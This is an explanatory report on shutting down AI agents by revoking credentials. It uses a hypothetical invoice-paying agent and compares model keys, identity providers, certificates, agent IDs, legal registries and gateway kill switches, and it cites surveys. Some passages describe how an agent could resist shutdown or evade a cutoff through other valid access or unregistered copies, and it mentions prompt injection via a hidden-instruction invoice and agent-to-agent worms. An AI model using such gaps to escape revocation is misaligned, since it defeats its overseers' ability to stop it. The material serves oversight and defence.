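# Revoking credentials to shut down AI agents: how reliable it is, what it breaks, and how to do it in stages

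## What keeps an AI agent running and what revoking a credential does

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, accounts and other services. The model itself only produces text. To read a mailbox, change a file or move money, the agent must send a request to another system, which acts only if the request comes with a credential it accepts. A credential is anything a program presents to gain access, such as a password, an API key, an access token, or a certificate with its private key.

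Revocation means declaring a credential invalid before its expiry date. Some proposals for stopping a dangerous agent rely on it. The people in charge get everyone else to stop accepting the agent's credential, so they don't need to find the software or switch it off. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for agents, calls this a "kill switch" and notes its main attraction, which is that it does not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation. An agent may keep running, but it cannot complete a transaction once the revocation has reached the other party, and much of the difficulty is in making sure that happens.

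Such an order can be wide or narrow. A total cutoff revokes every credential at once for a whole model, provider or customer. A staged cutoff revokes them in planned steps, from the narrowest step that might work to the widest, with a check after each.

### An agent that pays invoices

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices in a shared mailbox, has them checked against purchase orders, and sends payment orders to the bank.

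The agent's model runs on a provider's computers, and the agent reaches it with an API key, a secret string sent with each request. The key works for anyone who has it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that the service receiving the key cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one. The company's key has no expiry date, so it works until someone revokes it.

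For email and files, the agent uses an access token, which is a pass with an expiry time. The token comes from the company's identity provider, a service such as Microsoft Entra ID, Okta or Keycloak that checks who or what is asking and then issues tokens that other services accept. These tokens usually follow the OAuth standard, which lets a program act on someone's behalf without knowing that person's password. The agent's access token lasts an hour. The identity provider also gives the agent a refresh token so that nobody has to log in again every hour. The agent sends the refresh token only to the identity provider, which returns a new access token.

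The bank wants stronger proof, so the agent also has a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named system and which has an expiry date. A certificate authority, an organisation that signs certificates and can revoke them, confirms that the key belongs to that system. The agent's software keeps the matching private key secret. When the agent connects, the software signs a piece of data with the private key, and the bank verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. A thief who copies only the certificate can't produce that signature. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a security standard for bank transfers that extends this protection to access tokens by tying each token to a key that the client must prove it holds.

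Finally, the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, a second agent that compares each invoice with the purchase order in the accounting system. The sub-agent uses a delegated credential, which an agent obtains or passes on under someone else's authority. A well-made delegated token names both the employee who gave the authority and the agent that uses it. Many agents instead act as the employee, and South notes that it is then often impossible to tell the two apart in the logs. Revoking the agent's access in that case also cuts off the employee.

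### One payment, step by step

An invoice arrives on Monday morning.

1. The agent asks the email service for new messages and sends its access token along. The email service checks the token's signature and expiry time, and does so again on every later request.
2. The agent sends the text of the invoice to the model provider, with the API key. The provider looks the key up in its own records and runs the model, which returns the next step: check the purchase order. The agent goes back to the model after each step, so the provider checks the key many times for one invoice.
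3. The agent asks the identity provider for a narrower token for the sub-agent, good only for reading purchase orders. The identity provider checks the agent's own token before it issues the new one.
4. The sub-agent presents this delegated token to the accounting system. The accounting system asks the identity provider whether the token is still active, receives a yes, and returns the purchase order.
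5. The agent connects to the bank. The bank checks the certificate, and the proof that the agent has the private key, as the connection opens. The agent then sends the payment order, and the bank accepts it for Tuesday.
6. On Tuesday the bank's own systems transfer the money. Nobody checks any of the agent's credentials.

The bank checks the certificate when a connection starts, so a connection that is already open when somebody revokes the certificate can keep carrying orders until one side closes it. The Tuesday transfer is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, look for the last decision after which an action can proceed without further authorisation. Here the bank makes that decision on Monday, when it accepts the order. A company that revokes every credential on Monday evening still pays the invoice on Tuesday, unless it also gets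 the bank to withdraw the order.

### What each way of stopping leaves running

"Shutting down" can mean several different acts. Suppose the company does one of them on Monday evening, after the bank has accepted the order.

| Act | Effect in the example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Let the access token expire | The email and file services refuse the old token | The agent gets a new one with its refresh token and carries on |
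| Cancel the task | The software running the task receives a request to stop | Possibly the task itself; every credential still works; Tuesday's transfer |
| Stop the process | The agent's program on the company's server ends | A sub-agent on another machine; scheduled jobs; any other copy of the agent that has the credentials; Tuesday's transfer |
| Revoke the email and file tokens | The agent loses the mailbox and files, at the latest when its current access token runs out | Calls to the model; new payment orders to the bank; perhaps the sub-agent; Tuesday's transfer |
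| Revoke all the credentials | Every service refuses new requests once the revocation reaches it or the credential expires | Connections already open; Tuesday's transfer |
| Delete the agent's account at the identity provider | The identity provider issues no more tokens to the agent | The API key and the certificate, which other organisations issued; signed tokens until they expire; Tuesday's transfer |

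Token expiry is a useful backstop because it needs no action from anyone, but it stops an agent only if the identity provider also refuses to renew the token. Because expiry depends on time rather than the state of the work, a token can outlast its task, as Surapani and colleagues observe, or expire halfway through it.

Cancelling an agent's task may not stop the work. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Under its rules for long-running tasks, a server only has to acknowledge a cancellation request and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". An earlier version, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), was more misleading for operators because a cancelled task had to stay marked "cancelled" even if the work ran to completion. The revision scheduled for 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol,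 2026) replaced that version, and a task may now still show as "working" after a cancellation. Software that runs agents on a company's own machines has similar gaps. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks and found actions that took effect after a framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

Stopping the process is more certain than revoking a credential, but it stops only one program on one machine. The agent may already have queued work, set a timer or given a token to another agent, and none of these depends on the original program.

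Revocation takes effect at the services that would have to accept the agent's next request. How much one revocation covers depends on the identity provider. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), which defines the standard procedure, requires identity providers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a provider doesn't support revoking access tokens, the invoice agent can lose its refresh token and still read mail with its access token for up to an hour. The procedure also assumes that the program holding the token will request the revocation itself, for instance because a user has logged out. An operator who wants to cut off an agent without its cooperation has to use the identity provider's own controls or send the request in the agent's name.

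Even a revocation that takes effect immediately covers only the credential it names. Zhu and Wang list what may survive it: credentials the agent derived earlier, permissions a service has stored, work a service has already accepted, and actions that never depended on the revoked credential. In their tests, a previously scheduled action still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in the run that only withdrew the authority at its source. The receiving service refused the action in the runs where it had also set up its own block. The tests involved no outside provider, so they show that this failure can happen, but not how often.

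Deleting the account removes the identity as well as its current credentials. South argues for this after a compromise, because an agent that has lost its credentials may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other services, which somebody could use again. Surapani and colleagues instead want a "retired" state, separate from "suspended", so that the audit records survive. A company can meet both aims by removing the identity's rights everywhere and keeping the record of what it did, which an investigator will need.

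### Two ways of checking a credential

How quickly a revocation bites depends mostly on the checking service, the service that receives a credential and decides whether to accept it.

One method is to check with the issuer each time a credential is used. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardizes this check. The checking service sends the token to the identity provider, which looks up whether it issued the token and whether the token has expired or been revoked, then replies that the token is active or inactive. The accounting system in the example works this way. The model provider does much the same with the API key, but it can check its own records because it issued the key itself.

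The alternative is to trust a signature until the expiry date. The token itself lists whom it represents, what it permits and when it expires, and the issuer signs all of this. The email service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting anyone. A certificate works like this too, although a bank can add a separate check for revocation.

A service that checks with the issuer each time an agent presents a credential can block a revoked agent within moments, but it can't verify any credentials while the issuer is down. If the service instead checks only the credential's signature and expiry date, it keeps working during an outage but admits a revoked agent until its credential expires.

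If the company's identity provider went down at noon on Monday, the accounting system would reject both the sub-agent and the human bookkeepers, but anyone with an unexpired token could still use the mailbox. If the company instead revoked the agent's tokens at noon, the accounting system would reject the sub-agent's next request, but the email service might keep accepting the agent's requests until one o'clock.

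Most real arrangements fall somewhere in between. A checking service may store the issuer's answer for a while to save time, though Richer warns that this makes the answer less current. An issuer may keep signed tokens but make them short-lived, which Lodderstedt and colleagues offer as an alternative to contacting the service directly about each revocation. How short-lived the tokens can safely be depends on how long identity provider outages tend to last.

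Checking is harder when agents delegate to sub-agents. When an agent gets each sub-agent's token from the identity provider, the provider has a record of it and can revoke it. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder make a narrower token without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the issuer has no list of the tokens that exist. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes one remedy, in which every token refers to its parent and the checking service follows the references back up the chain. Revoking any token then disables everything below it, but longer chains take longer to check. With the tokens now in use, revocation reaches every sub-agent's credentials only where somebody has built such a mechanism and the services receiving the tokens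 use it, although *Law at the Speed of AI* treats this reach as a property of revocation itself.

### Questions to ask about any cutoff

Anyone who prepares, orders or judges a cutoff has to answer three questions about it.

Revoking the email token stops the invoice agent from reading new invoices, but the agent can still pay those it has already read.

The revocation lag is the time between the decision to revoke a credential and the last moment at which any service still accepts it. The slowest service determines this lag. In the example, that could be the email service, which might take up to an hour, even if the model provider refuses the API key within seconds.

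Revoking a credential can also cause a collateral outage, which is the loss of service to people and systems that were not the target. If the company's customer-service software uses the same API key as the invoice agent, revoking the key stops both. A subtler case, close to one that Zhu and Wang analyse, arises if the sub-agent also checks orders for the purchasing department under a separate authorisation. Shutting down everything beneath the invoice agent would then end work that the purchasing department was entitled to continue, but leaving the sub-agent running might let it finish the invoice agent's work under the purchasing authorisation.

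## Choosing which credential to revoke

The invoice agent depends on its model provider, the company's identity provider, a certificate authority and the bank, and any of them can refuse to serve it. Proposals for cutting off agents differ mainly in which party they rely on to refuse service. That choice determines how narrowly a cutoff can be targeted, who has to carry it out, and what the agent can still do afterwards.

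### The agent's access to its model

An agent that can't reach a model can't choose its next action. The company can revoke this access by deleting the API key, and the model provider can do so by disabling the key or suspending the company's account. The provider is the one that checks the key, so no one else has to be notified for the revocation to take effect.

If the company gave the invoice agent its own API key, revoking that key stops only that agent. But the provider may not be able to target one agent without the company's help. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that an API key identifies a user or a device, and that an account only separates one user's AI systems from another's. Neither shows the provider which of a customer's agents is sending a request. The provider may therefore have to suspend the whole account, which also stops everything else the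 company runs on it.

The agent's other credentials still work. Any program that holds the mailbox token, or the bank certificate and its private key, can keep using them, and jobs that need no further decision from the model will continue. The agent may also continue if the company set up its software to switch to a second model provider when the first one fails.

A gateway is a program that passes requests from a company's agents to their models, sometimes across several providers. The company controls the gateway, so it can block one agent there without revoking an API key that other agents share, as long as the gateway can tell the agents apart. The block has no effect on an agent that reaches a model by another route.

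The security company CrowdStrike released a product of this kind, the AI Kill Switch, on 3 November 2026. It blocks an agent's access to its models through CrowdStrike's own gateway or a connected third-party one, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). CrowdStrike's press release, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), claimed that a defender can also terminate the agent where it runs, stop it from launching again and cut off its network access. But EconoTimes reported that CrowdStrike was still developing its controls for cloud systems, identities, browsers and endpoints (the laptops and servers on which agents run), and had given no date for terminating agents on endpoints. The summary on CrowdStrike's own blog (2026) fits this narrower account, describing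 control over model access and a "foundation" for wider containment. A company that bought the product that month should have counted only on blocking model access at the gateway.

Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, reports that a person must decide both to cut the agent off and to let it back in. CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, called the choice "very binary", because the customer either kills the agent or doesn't. A company that wants to stop the agent's payments but let it keep reading invoices needs a different way to cut off access. Slashdot also quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who cautioned that the switch's value depends on how quickly somebody notices the abnormal behaviour, which environments the product covers, and whether an attacker has compromised the agent or the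 security software itself.

### The identity provider

One action at the identity provider can end an agent's access to many services, because they all accept its tokens. South recommends that services leave access decisions to a central identity provider instead of building their own logic. This approach works well inside one organisation, but it may fall short when an agent works across several organisations, runs for long periods without its user, or acts for several people at once.

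Okta, one of the large identity providers, also uses the name "kill switch", in its case for a procedure that an administrator carries out by hand. Okta lists three steps:

1. Disable the agent's record.
2. Disable the application linked to it.
3. Disable the associated authorization server, the component that issues the tokens.

After all three steps, the agent can't get new tokens, but tokens it already holds stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Before the third step, the administrator needs to check what other software gets its tokens from the same authorization server, because that software won't be able to get new ones either.

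No current Okta release triggers the procedure automatically, though the feature is on the company's product roadmap. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the person on duty.

CrowdStrike's gateway block cuts off an agent's access to the model but leaves its tokens in place, while Okta's procedure stops the supply of tokens without blocking the model. Neither is a general off switch, and a company that has only one of them and believes otherwise will discover the mistake in an emergency.

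If an agent logs in as an employee, an administrator can't cut it off without cutting off the employee too. South wants companies to replace such logins with delegated credentials, which an administrator can revoke without affecting the employee's own access. Delegation helps less when an agent works for a whole team whose members have different permissions, for example in a shared chat channel. South found no widely used protocol for that case.

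South describes two other weaknesses that affect a cutoff. The Model Context Protocol server between an agent and a tool has its own login to the tool, often custom-built for that connection, so disabling the agent at the identity provider doesn't necessarily end the server's access. Some servers have also let any program register itself and receive credentials. South objects that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients. It also weakens revocation, because revoking one registration's credentials achieves little if the same software can register again.

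### Certificates and agent IDs

To cut off only the invoice agent's access to the bank, the company can ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate that the agent shows the bank. If the bank checks for revocation, the agent can't open a new connection. The agent can still use the mailbox, the accounting system and the model, because they don't use that certificate.

Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 to give each running instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one continuing task, its own ID that would work across services. The ID would carry or link to other information, such as past incidents and the IDs of the agents that created the instance or that it created. It would not grant access by itself, but every service that received it could use it to identify which agent to refuse.

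The paper's example is an agent that recommends films and products to a user across many platforms. It malfunctions, spams discussion forums and overloads other services. Each service blocks the agent's ID and reports it to the deployer, the organisation that runs the AI system for the user. After receiving several reports about the same ID, the deployer investigates and may shut the agent down. Without IDs, a forum could still revoke the agent's API key and block its internet address, but the agent could then move to a service it hadn't used before, and nobody could tell that the complaints were about the same agent. The paper concedes that the disruption in such a case might be minor and that a deployer might ignore the reports.

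In theory, revoking an agent's ID is the most precise option. If the company runs twenty copies of the invoice agent on one API key, giving each copy its own ID lets the company single out the one that misbehaves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent ID to the process number that an operating system gives each running program, which lets the system monitor and restrict that program. An ID could also link a sub-agent to the agent that created it, which a token for a single service can't do.

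In practice, the precision depends on the deployers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that a deployer can't detect every new instance and that users can avoid the links between parent and child agents. An attacker who can present somebody else's ID is a worse problem, because services would then cut off the wrong agent. They propose digital signatures and other existing techniques to prevent this, and warn that people who rely too much on weak IDs could accuse innocent users. Revoking an ID also has no effect on services that don't recognise it, so the scheme gives little protection to its first adopters.

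In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues propose a second thing to revoke, a certificate containing claims about an agent's properties, such as which tools it can reach, how much it may do without approval and how it handles sensitive data. The bank's certificate shows which system holds a key, while this one would help the bank judge whether the system is fit to deal with. If an auditor learned that someone had hijacked the invoice agent, the auditor could withdraw this certificate. Every counterparty that requires one would then refuse to deal with the agent, whatever other credentials it held.

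Such certificates are only as reliable as the bodies that issue them. The paper cites TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it did not. The paper also leaves open when an issuer should revoke a certificate, which is the main question for anyone who would use one to cut off an agent. It notes only that claims about an agent's future behaviour may go out of date as the agent runs.

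### The legal authority behind the credentials

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes to revoke the authority from which an agent's credentials derive. In its scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), every agent has an entry in a registry that ties it to a legally responsible person or company. Contracts written partly as code state what the agent may do. Each participating organisation runs a checkpoint, which the paper calls a legal interlock, and the checkpoint allows or refuses every act before it happens. A revocation would run like this:

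1. A trigger occurs. The responsible person may give the order, a contract may end, an authority may rule against the agent, or the agent may copy itself without registering the copy.
2. The control system sends the revocation to the agent's own checkpoint, which refuses all further acts.
3. Every credential derived from the agent's registration becomes invalid, including those of its sub-agents.
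4. The revocation travels to the checkpoints of other organisations, and these refuse the agent as well.
5. The registry records the new status.

The paper presents this as an answer to the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who also worked on the ID proposal. Kolt observed that terminating an agent may cause heavy losses when the stakes are high, that the agent may be able to resist, and that somebody may have to intervene separately on each sub-agent. AULA proposes narrowing the agent's permissions when a full stop would do too much damage. The invoice agent, for example, could lose the right to pay but still be able to read. The paper argues that resistance matters less because the agent is refused at the other party's checkpoint. Sub-agents lose their credentials together with the agent above them.

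The answer on sub-agents holds only where services can trace a credential back to its source. The answer on costs can delay an urgent revocation, because parties may agree on periods for notice or for fixing a breach, and the system enforces these before the revocation takes effect. These periods suit a dispute over late deliveries, but if an agent is sending money to a fraudster, the contract must already include a trigger with no waiting period.

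AULA also addresses a legal problem that the technical proposals don't cover. Under common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but it doesn't by itself end the authority that others reasonably believe the agent has. A supplier who doesn't know about the revocation and deals with the agent in good faith may still be able to enforce the deal against the company. So a company that revokes an agent's credentials should also tell its counterparties. AULA's contracts could provide that a revocation counts as notice once the system has sent and recorded it. Extending that rule to people outside those contracts would take legislation, according to the paper.

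Technical controls would still stop the agent. The paper describes one called OpenShell, NVIDIA software that runs agents in isolated environments and replaces an agent's credentials whenever its environment restarts. AULA would pass its revocations to such controls and record both the legal act and the moment the agent stopped. Measuring the time between the two would be useful under any scheme. AULA is still a design, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

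### The service being acted on

The bank can stop accepting the agent's payment orders. This works whichever model the agent uses and wherever it runs. The agent can still act everywhere else.

A service can restrict an agent more selectively than an issuer can, because it sees what the agent is asking for. Surapani and colleagues argue that a service should authorise each action when the agent requests it, instead of trusting a broad credential granted at the start. In their account, the service should check whether the right person authorised this particular action, for this task and within these limits. A bank that works this way could refuse new payment orders and still let the agent read the balance, or it could refuse only payments to new recipients. However, whoever orders the cutoff needs the bank's agreement, and the bank needs a rule that separates the requests to refuse from those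 to allow.

When many agents misbehave at once, blocking them one by one takes too long. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that services give agents a separate channel, such as a dedicated interface or block of internet addresses. If a text-based worm began to spread from agent to agent, a service could close this channel. That would cut off harmless agents along with infected ones, but human customers would stay connected.

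The channel only helps if agents use it. The paper suggests attracting them with simpler interfaces and higher request limits, but warns that agents might soon learn to handle websites made for people and then have less reason to switch. South regards such agents as a separate problem, because an agent that works through a browser or controls a computer's screen bypasses the permission checks that services built for programs. If the invoice agent used the bank's ordinary website under an employee's login, closing the agent channel would not stop the payments. The bank would have to block the employee's login or recognise from behaviour that no human was at the keyboard. Chan and colleagues mention unusual speed as one possible sign, and note that CAPTCHAs (picture and text puzzles) tend to be unreliable.

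### When revocation works without the agent's cooperation

Revocation can stop an agent that resists shutdown, but only if every harmful action must go through a service that checks the revoked credential. The bank, for example, checks the invoice agent's credential before making each payment.

An agent with access to files on the machine where it runs can damage them without using a credential for any outside service. Only the machine's owner can prevent this, by removing the agent's access to the files or stopping its process.

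Revoking credentials is harder when the model runs on the user's own hardware. Suppose the company ran the invoice agent on its own server, using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters. There would be no model provider's API key to revoke, and the agent's requests would pass through a gateway only if the company chose to route them that way. The company could still switch off the server. But if the company itself were the source of the danger, or if somebody had copied the agent elsewhere, outsiders could only block the agent at the services it tried to use.

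The proposals mostly address this by having services require identification. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues consider a user who makes fraudulent phone calls with agents that have no IDs because the user runs them without a deployer. They suggest that the telephone company could require an ID before connecting a call. For honest people who run their own models, they suggest an automatic issuing service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates, and leave the details for later work. An automatic issuer would make IDs easy to get, but unless it also checked who was asking, it would make revoked IDs just as easy to replace.

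*Law at the Speed of AI* takes the same approach with its registry. Revoking an agent's credential doesn't affect an unregistered copy, which holds no credential derived from the original, but every participating bank or airline would refuse the copy because it isn't registered. The paper concedes that these measures don't prevent anyone from copying an open-weight model onto outside hardware, and claims only that they would reduce what such a copy could obtain from participating organisations.

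These replies change what services have to do. A service can enforce a revocation by rejecting agents on a list, but to stop agents that never had a credential from a known issuer, it must reject everyone who can't prove who they are. Banks already come close to doing this, but discussion forums don't. Chan and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that services which also deal with ordinary software would struggle to require IDs, since that software has none. The 2024 paper recommends limited experiments rather than a general requirement, and says that services should still admit AI systems without IDs, perhaps with lower limits on use. That is reasonable for privacy and openness, but it means that losing an ID would slow an agent down at many services without shutting it out.

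Revocation also fails against an agent that has other valid access. If the invoice agent can use an employee's login as well as its own token, it can still use the login after the token is revoked. AULA's rule that revoking a credential also revokes everything derived from it would not help, because the employee's login does not derive from the agent's registration. An agent ID would not help either, unless the service required one from everyone who used that login. The person in charge has to know every credential the agent can reach, including those that belong to somebody else.

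Revocation works without the agent's cooperation but depends on other organisations. An issuer has to revoke the credential, and services have to receive that information and check it. This dependence is worth accepting when the likely harm would involve a few services that strictly verify their customers' identities, as payment services do.

### The cuts applied to the invoice agent

For the invoice agent, the worst likely harm is a wrong payment. If the company knows that this is the danger, it should contact the bank first, because the bank can refuse the payments whatever else the agent has access to, and the company's other work can continue. If nobody yet understands what the agent is doing, it is better to block the agent's access to the model first, because the agent then can't choose new actions anywhere. Revoking only the mail and file tokens is a poor first choice in both situations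 because it doesn't stop the payments.

The table assumes the company acts on Monday evening. Tuesday's transfer goes ahead in every row unless the bank also withdraws the order it has accepted.

| Cut | Who makes it | How narrowly it can aim | What the agent loses | What the cut leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key or account at the model provider | The company or the provider | One agent if it has its own key; otherwise everything on the key or account | Its ability to choose the next step | Mail, file and bank credentials; any second model provider |
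| Gateway between agent and model | The company | One agent, if the gateway can tell agents apart | The same, for every model behind the gateway | The same credentials; any route around the gateway |
| Agent's access at the identity provider | The company's administrator | One agent if it has its own identity; otherwise its employee as well | New tokens at once; the mailbox and files within an hour | The model; payments of invoices it has already read |
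| Bank certificate | The certificate authority, at the company's request | One certificate | New connections to the bank, if the bank checks for revocation | The model, mailbox and accounting system; a bank connection already open |
| Agent ID, if services required one | Each service, and the deployer | One running copy of the agent | Every service that refuses the blocked ID | Other copies; services that don't ask for an ID |
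| Legal authority under AULA, if the services took part | The responsible person, a contract trigger or an authority | One agent with its sub-agents, or only some of its permissions | Every participating service, once the revocation arrives | Services outside the scheme; access that doesn't derive from the registration |
| The bank's own refusal | The bank | One credential, one customer or one kind of payment | New payment orders | Everything the agent does elsewhere |

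## Finding what else depends on the credential

Before an incident, a company needs an inventory of each agent's credentials and of everything else that relies on them. Revoking the invoice agent's API key, for example, would also stop the company's customer-service software. The company may decide to revoke the key anyway, but it needs to know about the software before payments start going wrong on Monday evening.

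### Building the inventory

1. List each agent's credentials, including any employee login it can use and any keys or passwords in the files and messages it can read.
2. For each credential, write down who issued it, who can revoke it, and how to reach that person at night.
3. Find out which other agents and programs use the same credential.
4. Trace what the agent has delegated to sub-agents and to agents at other organisations.
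5. For each credential, work out which people or services stop if it fails, and how long they can manage without it.

The first step is hard because employees now build agents inside ordinary office software. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports measurements that the security company Nudge Security took from its customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. Many of these agents ran on an API key or an OAuth grant (the permission an employee gives by clicking "allow") belonging to the person who built them, or on a connection shared by a whole team. Such an agent adds no new identity at the identity provider, and it runs on the platform's computers, where the security software on company laptops can't detect it. So somebody has to open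 each platform's administration page and note whose access each agent uses.

The company can also ask the model provider, the identity provider, the certificate authority and the bank for every credential they have issued to it, and then match these to agents and programs. It needs to find an owner or a reason for any credential left unmatched. This search also finds certificates nobody had listed. Some of the unmatched credentials will be harmless to revoke at once. Markovic notes that OAuth grants last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool.

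For the third step, the best evidence is the log of the service that checks the credential. It usually records the internet address behind each request and a short text the program sends to identify itself. Two programs that share a key tend to differ in at least one of these. The method works poorly for agents that act as employees. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey report from a non-profit industry body, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

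The search also has to go back far enough to catch programs that run rarely, since a monthly payroll program may not appear in a week of logs. Few companies could fill that gap from their agents' records. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports on a survey by the agent-management company Gravitee, in which only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days earlier. In the same survey, 40% of organisations had systems connected to agents at other organisations, so the fourth step will often require contacting another organisation's administrator.

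For the invoice agent, the finished inventory might look like this. The other users of each credential are invented.

| Credential | Who can revoke it | What else uses it | What the agent has delegated | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key for the model | The company or the model provider | Customer-service software | Use of the key by the sub-agent | Invoices; replies to customers, within minutes |
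| Mail and file tokens | The company's administrator | Nothing | A token for reading purchase orders | New invoices; order checks, if the administrator also revokes the sub-agent's token |
| Bank certificate | The certificate authority | The monthly payroll program | Nothing | Supplier payments; salaries, if payday comes before a replacement |
| An employee's login, which the agent can also use | The company's administrator | The employee | Nothing | That employee's own work |

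Revoking the bank certificate would stop salary payments as well as the agent's, because the payroll program uses the same certificate. Without the inventory, revoking it would look safe because it affects only one service. The company would do better to ask the bank to refuse the agent's payment orders, if the bank can tell them from the payroll program's, or to give the payroll program its own certificate before revoking the shared one.

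### How sharing decides the damage

Suppose a company runs 40 agents, with 20 answering customers, 10 writing reports, 6 handling purchasing and 4 processing invoices. One of the invoice agents misbehaves, so the company revokes the API key that agent uses.

| Arrangement | Agents stopped | Agents stopped that had done nothing wrong | Keys to manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all 40 agents | 40 | 39 | 1 |
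| A key for each agent | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| A key for each of the four tasks | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Grouping by task worked as well as it did because the trouble happened to arise in the company's smallest group. If a customer-service agent had misbehaved, revoking its key would have stopped 20 agents. Suppose each of the 40 agents is equally likely to be the one that misbehaves. The culprit is then in the group of 20 in 20 cases out of 40, and revoking that group's key stops 20 agents. Applying the same reasoning to the other groups gives an average of (20² + 10² + 6² + 4²) ÷ 40, or 13.8 agents stopped.

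A company that can manage only one more key should therefore split its largest group. Splitting the customer-service agents into two groups of ten lowers the average to 8.8, while splitting the invoice agents into two pairs lowers it only to 13.6.

The number of agents stopped is an imperfect measure of damage. When each task has its own key, revoking the key for invoices stops all invoice processing. The company could instead assign each key to a few agents from every task, so that revoking one would slow every task without stopping any. This might work for an API key that only gives access to a model. It is a poor idea for credentials that carry permissions, because a credential shared across tasks must allow everything any of them requires, and a misbehaving invoice agent could then read customer records.

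Agents on the same task are also likely to fail together. All four invoice agents read the same mailbox, so an invoice with hidden instructions that misled one could mislead the rest. It would then be correct to stop all four. If each agent has its own key, with a record of its task, the company can revoke one key or all four, but it then has 40 keys to store, replace and keep on the list. Software can do most of the storing and replacing, though somebody still has to notice when an agent changes jobs or its owner leaves.

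With separate keys, the provider can also tell which agent is at fault, but the keys need separate storage. If all 40 keys are in one file that the misbehaving agent can read, the company has to revoke all 40.

A company whose agents share a key can avoid the outage by issuing a second key, moving the other 39 agents to it and then revoking the first. If the move takes three hours, the misbehaving agent can keep using the first key during that time, which the company may not be able to accept.

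### What companies know about their agents

Surveys suggest that many companies couldn't fill in the inventory today. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 security executives. Only 47% were confident they could identify all the agents in their organisation, and 21% used shared credentials or broad service accounts (accounts for programs instead of people) to control agents' access. In Gravitee's survey of 900 technology leaders in the UK and US, reported by DIGIT, only 17% of organisations gave every agent its own identity.

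The Cloud Security Alliance has published several surveys on the subject, each for a different sponsor. In one from autumn 2025 with 285 responses, agents most often logged in with static API keys, usernames and passwords, or shared service accounts. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time list of their agents, and 8% had no list. The Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. According to The Paypers, 82% of their organisations had agents they hadn't known about.

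Surveys conflict on how many organizations can stop an agent quickly. In Okta's survey, 26% of respondents said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, and 5% could not identify or stop one at all. In Gravitee's, only 6% said they could revoke access within an hour. Anyone who can do it in minutes can do it in an hour, so both figures can't be right for the same population. But the samples differ, since Okta surveyed security executives in six countries, a quarter of them in Japan, and Gravitee surveyed technology leaders in two. In a survey by Salt Security, another vendor, 17.5% said they could stop agents automatically, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*.

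Survey respondents were rating themselves, and they may not know how fast they can revoke an agent's access. In a survey of 202 IT and security leaders at large companies, reported by SecurityBrief UK, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to the necessary access when setting them up. A company can find out how fast it can revoke access by timing itself on a harmless agent.

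Figures for incidents vary even more. Livingston (2026), in *The AI agent kill switch problem*, reports that 41% of organisations say an AI agent has led to a security incident. Before comparing that figure with any other, a reader needs to know who answered, what counted as an incident and who paid for the survey. Other surveys show how much these matter:

- An earlier Gravitee survey, quoted by CIO Dive (2026), put the share at 88%, but it counted incidents that firms had "experienced or suspected". Gravitee's November survey of incidents that organisations had experienced gave 52%.
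- In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 60% had had or suspected an incident, but only 35% had confirmed one. The survey covered "AI" in a broad sense that took in chat tools and compliance automation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* explains.
- VentureBeat arrived at 54% by adding near-misses (36%) to confirmed incidents (18%).
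- A Cloud Security Alliance survey with 445 responses found that 47% had had an incident involving an agent. Its sponsor, the agent-security company Zenity, paid for the work and helped write the questions, as Cloud Security Alliance discloses.

The answer ranges from 18% to 88%, depending largely on what counts. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell products for controlling agents or their access, which doesn't make the answers false but is a reason to read the questions closely. The surveys also count organisations, so a company with one minor incident among 150 agents counts the same as one that lost its customer database.

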